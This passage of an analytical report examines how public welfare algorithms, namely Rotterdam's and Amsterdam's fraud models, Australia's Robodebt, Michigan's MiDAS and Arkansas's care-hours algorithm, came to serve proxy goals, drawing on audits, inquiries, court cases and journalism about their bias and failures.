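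Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes firms that take a technology-first approach by hiring AI developers, giving them large budgets, and sending them around the business to find problems they can solve with AI. The management researcher Arvind Karunakaran says that many of these in-house projects fail or don't deliver the promised value. This evidence still lacks a comparison group of staff sent to look for problems without deciding in advance that AI would be the answer.

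Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab in Cardiff identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled (*Automating Public Services*, 2022). The recorded reasons included doubts about whether the systems worked, legal challenges, and criticism from journalists and campaigners. These reasons seldom show how a project began. For example, a court may stop a system because the agency had no legal power to run it, whether the idea came from a supplier or from a well-defined need. The count also leaves out systems that nobody challenged, some of which may serve proxy goals unnoticed.

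### Failure and proxy goals are different outcomes

A project can fail for reasons unrelated to its target. Bojinov led a team at LinkedIn that built a tool to help employees analyse data. In early experiments, it cut analysis time from days to a few hours, and intended users had advised the team throughout. Few people used it after the launch because they did not understand how it worked or know who would be at fault if it was wrong. The team won more trust by explaining the product and did not need to change its target. By contrast, the hospital model that predicted cost was a commercial success and was used routinely while it underestimated the needs of Black patients.

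High failure rates among technology-first projects would therefore not show that they produce more proxy goals. Suppose 100 projects begin with a technology and 100 with a need. Of the technology-first projects, 80 are abandoned and 20 are deployed, 10 of which serve a proxy goal. Of the need-first projects, 60 are abandoned and 40 are deployed, 12 of which serve one. An auditor who looked only at deployed systems would find proxy goals more often in the technology-first group (50 per cent against 30 per cent), but a researcher who followed every project from the beginning would find them more often in the need-first group (12 per cent against 10 per cent).

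## Audits and a field trial of welfare fraud models: Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Two Dutch cities have disclosed enough about their welfare fraud models for outsiders to follow each project from plans to results. Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to help decide which people on social assistance to investigate. Amsterdam spent years building one it hoped would be fairer, tried it on live applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. The cities took very different precautions, but both trained their models on the results of past investigations.

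### What outsiders could examine

Rotterdam released material on its welfare fraud model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, after nearly two years of requests and negotiation. When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data on a similar system, the city complied immediately.

| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes | Yes |
| Trained model | The version used in 2020 and 2021 | Versions from before and after a correction for bias |
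| Training data | Individual records, without the results of the investigations | Totals only |
| Results for people the model scored | Summaries of overall performance | Totals by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, including the live pilot |

Rotterdam meant to send charts instead of its training data, but the file also contained the individual records. In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the city from sharing records, so the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals. This arrangement requires some trust in the officials. They could not reproduce their original split between training and test data, and some figures differ from the city's own bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

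This access is much more informative than a model's output alone. An outsider who sees that a model flags more women than men can't tell whether the score is raised by gender itself or by something that goes with it, such as age. To test this with the Rotterdam model, the reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. Project documents also show which past results a city counted as positive cases, which nobody can work out from a list of flagged people.

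### How Rotterdam arrived at its target

The municipality's own account of the project, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), contains signs of both technology-first and savings-first scoping. The enforcement department wanted a better way to find unlawful payments. The project became urgent because Rotterdam had promised a group of twelve municipalities that it would explore text mining (the automated analysis of free text such as caseworkers' notes) and have results by 1 January 2017. Learning new data techniques was an explicit secondary goal. The team also estimated that the city could save about €2 million a year by using the finished model to choose 3,000 people to investigate.

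The first phase's research questions were whether a risk model could predict unlawful payments better than existing methods and whether free text would improve the predictions. Both assumed that the enforcement department needed a model. Adding counts of about 1,400 common words to the data made no significant difference to the predictions.

The consulting firm Accenture and a local university of applied sciences worked on the project with city staff. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" from the system in 2017. The firm says its part was to deliver a "startup model", which it handed over when its contract ended in 2018.

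The project's name refers to benefit fraud, but its target variable was something else. The team decided against deliberate fraud as a target because the available data could not always establish intent. It chose *onrechtmatigheid*, or unlawfulness, which it defined as receiving more benefit than one is entitled to. In the records, a past investigation counted as positive if any of these held:

- the field for an amount to be reclaimed was not empty;
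- the investigation ended the person's benefit;
- the investigation led to an adjustment of the benefit.

This puts a forgotten form in the same category as a planned deception, as the British model of inaccurate claims did. The rule also doesn't distinguish between upward and downward adjustments, so as written, it would count someone as a positive case if an investigator found that they had been underpaid. Rotterdam later told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to stop people from receiving "too much or too little income for too long". A model with this target could not serve the aim of preventing underpayment, and might have treated underpaid people as suspects.

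The city's public explanations also blurred the distinction. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021), a set of written answers to parliament, a minister relayed the city's explanation that the model estimated the risk of fraud but did not detect it. The next sentence described the same estimate as the chance that something was wrong with the lawfulness of a benefit.

Mistakes and fraud have different remedies. Rotterdam itself says that many violations arise because people must immediately report small changes in their finances or living situation, through a process that many of them don't understand. The trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to help people with this paperwork instead of profiling them. This would do little about organised fraud, but it could prevent many of the mistakes that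 the model learned to predict.

### What past investigations taught the model

The team's first model was 100 per cent accurate because its inputs included the results of the investigations. The team removed those columns, and the next version rated people living in Suriname or Breda as especially likely to be receiving benefits unlawfully. Investigators had presumably corrected these people's addresses after discovering where they really lived. The team eventually wrote a script, which it called Tardis, to reconstruct what the city had known just before each investigation.

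The script could not correct for how the city had chosen whom to investigate. Nearly all the investigations had begun with a signal, such as a tip from the public. Between 50 and 60 per cent of the people in the early data sets had a positive label, whereas earlier random samples suggested a rate of 10 to 25 per cent among everyone on benefits. Gemeente Rotterdam recognised that a good score on these data might not carry over to that wider group, and ran a pilot to test this.

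The pilot was well designed in several respects. Investigators examined 151 people drawn at random from the thousand with the highest scores, and 101 drawn at random from everyone on benefits. The groups were mixed, and the investigators did not know which group each person was in.

| Result of the investigation | High-risk group (151) | Random group (101) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit ended | 22.5% | 8.9% |
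| City reclaimed money | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| Either or both (a "hit") | 40.4% | 30.7% |
| Average amount reclaimed | €2,576 | €3,187 |

The team had said in advance that the pilot would succeed if the high-risk group had a higher hit rate. It did, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The report nevertheless concludes that the model works, mainly because of the larger gap in ended benefits (p < 0.01). The model did not help the city find more cases with money to reclaim, and the amounts were smaller on average.

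Even the table's result for ended benefits may overstate what the city gained from investigating high scorers. Of the 700 people selected, 242 dropped out before the investigations began, many because they no longer received a benefit. Out-of-date records explained some of these cases, but high scorers had also left for work or study more often than people in the random group (8 per cent against 3 per cent). The team suspected that frequent contact with the city predicted both leaving for work or study and losing a benefit after an investigation, while the model had learned only about the second. If so, some of the 34 people in the high-risk group whose benefits ended might soon have left welfare without an investigation.

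The inputs support this suspicion. Nine of them dominated the pilot model, and almost all described the city's record-keeping, such as the number of appointments in the past year or how fully caseworkers had completed a person's profile. Everyone in the high-risk group already had an entry in the city's fraud records, compared with 31 per cent of the random group. The team warned that the model might keep selecting the same people, which would add to their records and reinforce its predictions. It suggested building a separate model for people with no such history.

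The label also seems to have depended on where and when investigators looked. The hit rate was 24 per cent in a random sample from 2015, 31 per cent in the pilot's random group, and 16 per cent in roughly the first thousand cases of a later random sample from one part of the city. Some variation is to be expected because these were different groups of people, but the project team thought that changes in investigators' choices might partly explain the high number of reclaims in the pilot. If so, the label would be unreliable, because the same conduct could get a different label in a different year.

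### Whom the Rotterdam model flagged

The version the reporters examined, from 2020 and 2021, used 315 inputs and was trained on 12,707 past investigations. It was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each of its 500 trees sorted people by up to nine questions about their data, and each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The combined result was a risk score between 0 and 1.

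Fifty-four inputs recorded caseworkers' subjective assessments. For some comment fields, the data recorded only whether they were filled in, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score as "shows no desire to achieve results". Officials ranked some 30,000 people by score. According to Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), the city investigated about a thousand people a year because of the model, up to a third of everyone it investigated. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes an earlier disclosure, which revealed that hundreds of people with high scores had lost their benefits since 2018.

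Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the performance data for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". In a random sample, about 21 per cent of recipients had broken some rule. If the city's figure applies to the people selected for investigation, about 32 of every 100 would have broken a rule. That is better than chance, but the other 68 would have been investigated needlessly.

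Lighthouse Reports changed one characteristic at a time and found that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk tenth, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. In the unaltered data, parents and people with money problems were each more than twice as likely to be in that tenth as people without those characteristics. The model flagged more than five times as many people when the reporters gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother as when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man.

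Age had the greatest influence on the model's risk scores, and younger people scored higher. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880, so there was little data to support the scores of the group the model rated as the highest risk.

These tests measure who gets flagged but can't show whether the flags are right. Lighthouse Reports did not have the results of the investigations, so it could not check whether young people or parents broke the rules more often, a limitation it states clearly. Even with those results, a higher recorded rate of violations could mean that investigators had investigated those groups more closely.

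In April 2021 the city's court of audit, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published a critical report, summarised on its page *gekleurde technologie*. The court warned that the fraud model could produce biased results, for example by using low literacy as a proxy, and found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods. The 2017 pilot had compared the model with random selection, but its groups were too small for a reliable comparison with the enforcement department's existing profiles. Rotterdam suspended the model later in 2021 and was choosing people at random in 2023 while it worked on a replacement.

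### Smart Check's aims and its label

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworkers who read each new application for social assistance and decide whether to send it to investigators. City documents listed four goals: to investigate fewer applicants, to reject a higher share of those investigated, to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and to get better results than caseworkers.

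Amsterdam built Smart Check to meet a recognisable need. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser, as saying that the city wanted to check only the people who really needed checking. More than half of the city's investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and payments may be late in the meantime, so applicants also benefit from fewer needless investigations. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Smart Check was therefore closer to need-first scoping than the Rotterdam project, although enforcement staff and data scientists had defined the need.

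Amsterdam's model was trained to predict whether an application was "worthy of investigation". The city took its examples from 3,400 past investigations and admitted that the labels were partly subjective. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 per cent of people. As in Rotterdam, the data described people whom somebody already had reason to suspect.

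This label also differs slightly from what the city wanted to know. An investigation can end in a rejection, a smaller payment or a request to correct the paperwork. The city mentioned rejections in its aim, but an application might be worth investigating and need only a missing document. Even a model that predicted the label perfectly would therefore send some people to investigators when a phone call would have been enough.

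The rest of the design was much more careful than Rotterdam's. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how each input contributes to a score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for them. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

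### Testing and correcting for bias

Before deploying the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and asked experts to re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a better test than held-out data because it produced new judgments on applications that nobody had selected as suspicious.

To look for bias, the city had to define equal treatment. The figures below, which Lighthouse Reports calculated for the original model, show how much the findings of bias depend on that definition.

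| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantages non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag is more likely to be wrong if the applicant is Dutch. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

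The developers corrected this by reweighting the training cases. Among applications labelled worthy of investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among the other applications. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not examined.

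All of these measures except the first are calculated as if the label were correct. They can show that the model makes more mistakes about one group, but they count only what investigators would consider mistakes. If investigators had tended to see a migrant's incomplete form as suspicious and a Dutch applicant's as careless, a model that copied them perfectly would have had no false positives by these measures.

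Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, roughly the reverse of the original model's pattern. The results let the city judge Smart Check against the existing process instead of an ideal one.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports describes the model as fully replacing the old screening. Both accounts may be consistent with the city's own description, in which the model screened every application and an enforcement worker then checked the ones it flagged. The main comparison was therefore with caseworkers' earlier performance, not with a parallel group of applications. Ordinary staff handled the applications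 that the model passed and could still refer them, but the city would have missed some that the model should have flagged.

Smart Check failed on its main aims. It flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the ones that deserved investigation. The bias had also returned, in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others.

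Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low for live applications. In an invented example, a model flags 70 per cent of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 training cases, half of which deserve investigation, it flags 350 correctly and 150 wrongly, so 70 per cent of its flags are right. Among 1,000 live applications, of which only 70 deserve investigation, the same model flags 49 correctly and 279 wrongly, so only 15 per cent of its flags are right.

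The city could have raised the threshold to reduce the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction may have fitted the training cases too closely, or the live applicants may have differed from earlier ones in ways nobody measured. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating.

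In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot would stop. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify a model with such bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased.

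### The register entry

The Dutch government has a public register of algorithms, and Amsterdam added Smart Check to it before the pilot. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness* in the automatic English translation, is marked "out of use". It was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the pilot, but its claims about the model still date from before the pilot.

| | Register entry | Reporters' account of the pilot |
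|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics | More likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants |
| Effectiveness | Judges better than a staff member which applications to investigate | No better than caseworkers |
| Proportionality | Fewer needless investigations | More applications flagged |
| Dates of the pilot | April to July 2023 | June to August 2023 |

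The claims about equality and effectiveness match the city's internal tests, so they were probably honest when written. The statement about proportionality was a forecast. A resident who reads the entry today would learn that Amsterdam no longer uses the model but not that it had failed, and might reasonably conclude that the city had given up something that worked.

### Did the council object to the model or to the problem?

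In autumn 2021, about two years after design work on Smart Check began, Amsterdam city staff first presented it to the city's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent recipients. The council's comments led the developers to drop several inputs, including age. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

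Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, said it opposed the pilot partly because the computer system might discriminate, and the pilot proved the council right on that point. But the city had already changed the model in response to the council's comments without winning its support, which suggests that a better model would not have been enough.

At a referral rate of about 7 per cent, caseworkers would have sent about 112 of the pilot's 1,600 applications for investigation, and more than half of those investigations would have found nothing. A perfect version of Smart Check would have spared around 60 people a needless investigation. But the city would still have scored the other 1,500 or so applicants, and the council's objection about proportionality would still have applied.

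Council members and other advocates named different problems, including benefits that did not keep up with the cost of living, the duty to document every change that might affect a claim, and the city's distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. That is close to the need-first brief of the invented benefits office, which no improvement to a model that screens applications could have met.

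The council therefore objected mainly to the problem the city had chosen. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check and thought fear of another scandal had made its members too emotional. He may be right that they would have refused any version, but one would also expect them to refuse if the city decided it wanted a fraud model before consulting people about how to build it. Elected councillors had even less say, since they heard about the project only in the month the city planned to start the pilot.

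### Different beginnings, the same kind of records

The two projects give little support to the idea that a better starting point leads to a better target. Rotterdam began with a promise to try text mining and a hope of savings, while Amsterdam began with aims that applicants could partly share. Both then used labels from past investigations, because those were the cases with a recorded result. Amsterdam could have paid experts to examine a random sample of applications and trained the model on their findings. This would have removed the distortion from earlier suspicion, though the labels would still have depended on what experts thought worth investigating. Amsterdam came close when it re-examined flagged applications before the pilot, but it used those findings to test the model rather than train it.

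The aims seem to have mattered more when the cities judged the results. Rotterdam's pilot was the better test of prediction because it had a random control group and its investigators did not know which people the model had flagged. But the model only had to produce more hits than random selection to succeed, and the team accepted a difference that might have been due to chance. Amsterdam had a weaker comparison but stricter written criteria, which were fewer investigations and no bias. Its model failed both by producing more investigations and a new bias. Rotterdam used its model for about four years before suspending it, whereas Amsterdam stopped after a few months.

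Politics could also explain why Amsterdam stopped its model. Between the two pilots, the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Reporters then exposed the Rotterdam model in March 2023, shortly before Amsterdam's pilot. An Amsterdam official therefore had strong reasons to stop a biased fraud model, whatever its original aims. Looking back, Bodaar thought it was perhaps "unfortunate to immediately use one of the most complicated systems", which suggests that the city might have tried simpler remedies first. IJmker, a Green member of the city council, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

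Two cities in one country are too small a sample to show how common these problems are. These cities are also unusual because they let outsiders examine their systems. Lighthouse Reports approached dozens of cities before Rotterdam gave it a model, and Amsterdam cooperated partly because it was confident in its work. Agencies that refuse may have worse systems, or they may just be more cautious about privacy.

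France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias. By June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center, campaigners were taking the agency to court over claims that the model discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities. A court could find that the model treats these groups unfairly without deciding whether the model's target was a good measure of fraud.

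## Official inquiries into automated benefits decisions

Unlike the two Dutch fraud models, many systems that decide benefits are not trained on past cases but apply rules that officials or contractors have written. In the notation used earlier, such a system has a measurement rule, g, but no predictive model, f, so there are no held-out test scores to draw a team towards a predictable target. If these systems still serve proxy goals, the more likely causes are that the proxy was already on file, as at CarCorp, or that someone had a savings target to meet.

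Three automated benefits systems harmed so many people that inquiries, auditors and courts obtained documents about them. Australia used Robodebt to demand money from people who had received social security payments. Michigan used MiDAS to accuse people on unemployment benefit of fraud. In Arkansas, an algorithm set how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people received.

### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

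Under Australian social security law, a person's benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight. The tax office could tell the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, what someone had earned in a year. From 2015 to 2019 the department used the annual figure to look for people who had under-reported their earnings. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes it, the automated process had five steps:

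- take the person's employment income for the year from tax office records;
- divide it equally among the fortnights of that year;
- compare the average with the income the person reported for each fortnight;
- invite the person to explain any excess;
- if they fail to, treat the excess as undeclared income and demand repayment of the benefit it would have cost them.

Suppose benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight, and someone earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the 13 fortnights they spend on benefit, and reports this correctly. (All amounts for Robodebt are in Australian dollars.)

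| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit the person should lose | – | $0 |
| Benefit the formula takes back | – | (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = $450 |

The person owes nothing, but the department demands 13 × $450 = $5,850.

Errors like this don't cancel out across claimants, because people tend to claim in the fortnights when they earn least. An annual average therefore usually overstates what they earned while on benefit. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who earned $1,300 in each of two fortnights on benefit, reported neither, and earned nothing else that year would owe $1,200 (2 × $600). Their average income is only $100 a fortnight, so the formula produces no debt.

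The person in the first example could avoid the debt by proving when they had worked. But the department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people would have needed payslips that were several years old.

### A savings target and a legal warning

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes at length from the 2023 report of the royal commission, a public inquiry into the scheme. These extracts and the anti-corruption report show fairly precisely when the scheme began.

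The Department of Human Services raised the idea in late 2014 as the "PAYG Clean Up proposal" (PAYG refers to Pay-As-You-Go tax records). The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, asked its lawyers for advice, and they were concerned that averaging might conflict with legislation that required actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. Officials therefore knew about the problem in the worked example before the proposal reached any minister.

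In January 2015 the new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat" and linked his portfolio to the government's aim of balancing the budget. The royal commission found that senior officials knew of the drive for savings and that a sense of pressure spread down through management. On 20 February Morrison approved further work on a proposal that said the law would have to change. By 3 March a new version said that no legislation was needed. Its drafters had avoided the legal problem by not mentioning averaging and by stating, falsely, that the department would assess income as before. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching income records. According to LSJ, the measure was to cover more than 850,000 possible overpayments.

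The royal commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently been reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct, but that Mark Withnell, a senior official at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the other department while they were preparing the proposal.

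In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of public servants obliging ministers "on a quest for savings". This supports a savings-first reading of the scheme that Cabinet approved. The idea is harder to classify, because officials had proposed using the tax records before Morrison's interview. Plausibly, they thought of the method because the data was available, and it became a national programme because of the savings target, although the department may already have been looking for savings in 2014.

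A savings target was also a poor check on the method, because false debts count toward it just as genuine ones do. In the worked example the correct saving is zero, but if the person pays, the department records a saving of $5,850. The more the formula overstates people's income, the better the scheme appears to perform, at least until someone challenges the debts. This measure would have rewarded the error even if staff had been honest about the legal advice.

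### Four years to stop, and more than a decade to pay

By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. In April the Ombudsman found that it was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The scheme resumed and ended in November 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. By then a tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in many cases.

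According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government claimed at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, then later cancelled the debts and refunded the money. A first class-action settlement in 2021 added about $112 million.

Documents from the royal commission then led to a second settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. It provides up to $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. People close to someone who died can also claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death and they suffered a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, as of October 2026, fixed payments were expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments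 to people who want an individual assessment were expected to start in mid-2028.

The two settlements total as much as $660 million on top of the refunds, so the scheme failed even as a way to save money.

A brief written for claimants might have been to pay everyone the right amount for each fortnight. Under that brief, averaged earnings could not prove a debt, because the right amount depends on when the person earned the money. Staff could still have used tax records to choose whose fortnightly earnings to check.

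However, the legislation already said much the same thing, and government lawyers had pointed this out. Officials who could remove a legal warning from a Cabinet proposal could probably have removed an inconvenient statement of need too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency design its processes primarily for recipients and test new schemes with them in mind. It also recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needed a change in the law and attach any legal advice on that question. The second recommendation would probably have done more to prevent this failure, because the attached advice would have shown other ministers the 2014 warning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that the government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process.

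### MiDAS: conflicting records as evidence of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency uses the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to collect unemployment taxes from employers and pay benefits to people out of work. OPEN MINDS's *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) says that MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe in October 2013. The goals for MiDAS included better customer service, more accurate data and lower operating costs.

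Michigan's MiDAS system determined whether people who had received benefits had committed fraud. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), MiDAS was programmed to let the agency stop payment when the agency received conflicting information about a material fact. The Associated Press (2017) reports that a class action filed in 2015 alleges the software sent out questions and then determined on its own that payments had been improper.

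Conflicting information is a reasonable ground for asking questions, but it is poor evidence of intent to defraud. If an employer reports that a worker resigned and the worker says the employer ended the job, at least one account is wrong, but the worker may have misunderstood the form or the employer may have ticked the wrong box. Rotterdam and the British benefits department chose targets that did not depend on intent, while Michigan kept the word "fraud" and its penalties. In Rotterdam, a score led to a person investigating the case, whereas a determination by Michigan's MiDAS system could itself be an accusation.

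If a rule treats every conflict as fraud, its error rate is the share of conflicts that have an innocent explanation. A review made public in December 2016 found that 93 per cent of the computer system's fraud determinations between October 2013 and early August 2015 were wrong. This figure doesn't cover all unemployment claims or the fraud cases that staff decided. It also doesn't show how many of the accused had been overpaid, because a person can receive too much money without having lied.

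FOX 17 (2016), a Michigan broadcaster, reported that the system had led to innocent people being fined tens of thousands of dollars. In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start to check the system's findings. A state audit the following spring still found that the agency needed to explain more clearly to people why it was accusing them.

An earlier audit, reported by FOX 17 (2016), found that the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The audit's figures begin before MiDAS was launched, so the system may not account for the whole backlog. Judges sided with the agency in only 21 per cent of the appeals that did not involve fraud. People who appeal tend to have stronger cases than those who don't, but this still suggests that the agency's problems were not limited to fraud cases. One lawyer described clients who won but had taken time off work and travelled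 to hearings in person, only to find that the case had been dismissed.

The stated goals don't fit neatly under any of the three starting points. Michigan was replacing an old computer, not looking for a use for a new tool. Lower operating costs were one goal among several, so the project was only partly savings-first. "Better customer service" sounds like a claimant's need, but it was too general to rule out treating a conflict as fraud. The goals also don't explain the agency's most important decision, which was to let a program make findings of fraud.

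A more precise brief, such as paying every eligible person the correct amount on time, would have given staff a reason to resolve conflicts before stopping payments. But the agency would still have needed a way to identify fraud, which this brief doesn't provide. The Oracle Test that Guerdan and colleagues recommend would have been more useful, because it would have shown that even if MiDAS had detected conflicts in the records perfectly, the agency would not have known who had lied.

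### Arkansas: a questionnaire that came to set hours of care

ARChoices is an Arkansas programme that pays for help with tasks such as washing, eating and getting out of bed, so that people can stay out of nursing homes. It is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes. A nurse used to visit each person and decide how many hours of help they should receive.

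The Arkansas Department of Human Services says this changed in two stages. In 2013 it replaced a paper form with an assessment tool called ArPath, which it says it used only to decide who was eligible. In January 2016 it began using the ArPath answers and an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) to set each person's hours. The federal Medicaid agency had approved the merged programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool to do this.

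*ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers sued the state, explains that nurses still asked more than 280 questions but could no longer decide how many hours of care each person received. An algorithm placed each person in one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group received the same number of hours. The state set these numbers and later admitted in court that it had lost the data behind them.

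The algorithm came from interRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, explains that it determined how much care one group should receive relative to another, while the state decided how many hours to put in. This can be written as

H = w × b,

where H is a person's weekly hours, w is the relative weight of their group and b is a base number of hours. Suppose three groups have weights of 1, 2 and 3. With a base of 15 hours, they receive 15, 30 and 45 hours. With a base of 10, they receive 10, 20 and 30. The ranking is the same in both cases, but someone in the top group who needs 40 hours has enough help only with the higher base. Studies that show the groups to be well ordered therefore can't show that a state gives people enough care.

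Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. After an assessment in 2016, this fell to 32, although her condition had not improved. According to Legal Aid, a state review in May of that year found that 47 per cent of people on the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. Plaintiffs in one lawsuit described going without food, remaining in soiled clothing and missing treatments, among other harms, according to a summary by midpage (2017).

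The total effect on care is less certain. State officials said that many people's hours had risen, but the state produced no data on the size of the increases or cuts. The often-quoted average cut of 43 per cent, which appears in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, is the plaintiffs' allegation about their own hours, not an average for the programme.

### Coding errors and a poor proxy

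Some of the cuts came from mistakes in the software. During a trial, Brant Fries of interRAI worked through one plaintiff's assessment by hand. The state's lawyers then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and promised to restore the plaintiff's hours. The litigation also revealed that the software supplier had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and in most cases lowered their hours.

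The supplier had also used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries estimated the omission disadvantaged about 19 per cent of beneficiaries, but called the choice of version a "very, very marginal call" and not an error. New York used the same version.

The cerebral palsy mistake would have been a mistake under any brief, because the software did not do what its designers intended. With a proxy goal, the software can work exactly as intended and still give people too little help. Correcting the code would not have shown whether 32 hours was enough for Dobbs.

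The easiest way to find out was to let a nurse who had seen the person change the result, but the state had removed that option. Fries says he recommends allowing some human adjustment and a gradual transition, and that Arkansas officials did not take his advice. Formal appeals were a weak substitute. At one point before the court ruling, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. According to Legal Aid, senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it, so people who appealed could hardly have known what to challenge.

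### Rulings about notice

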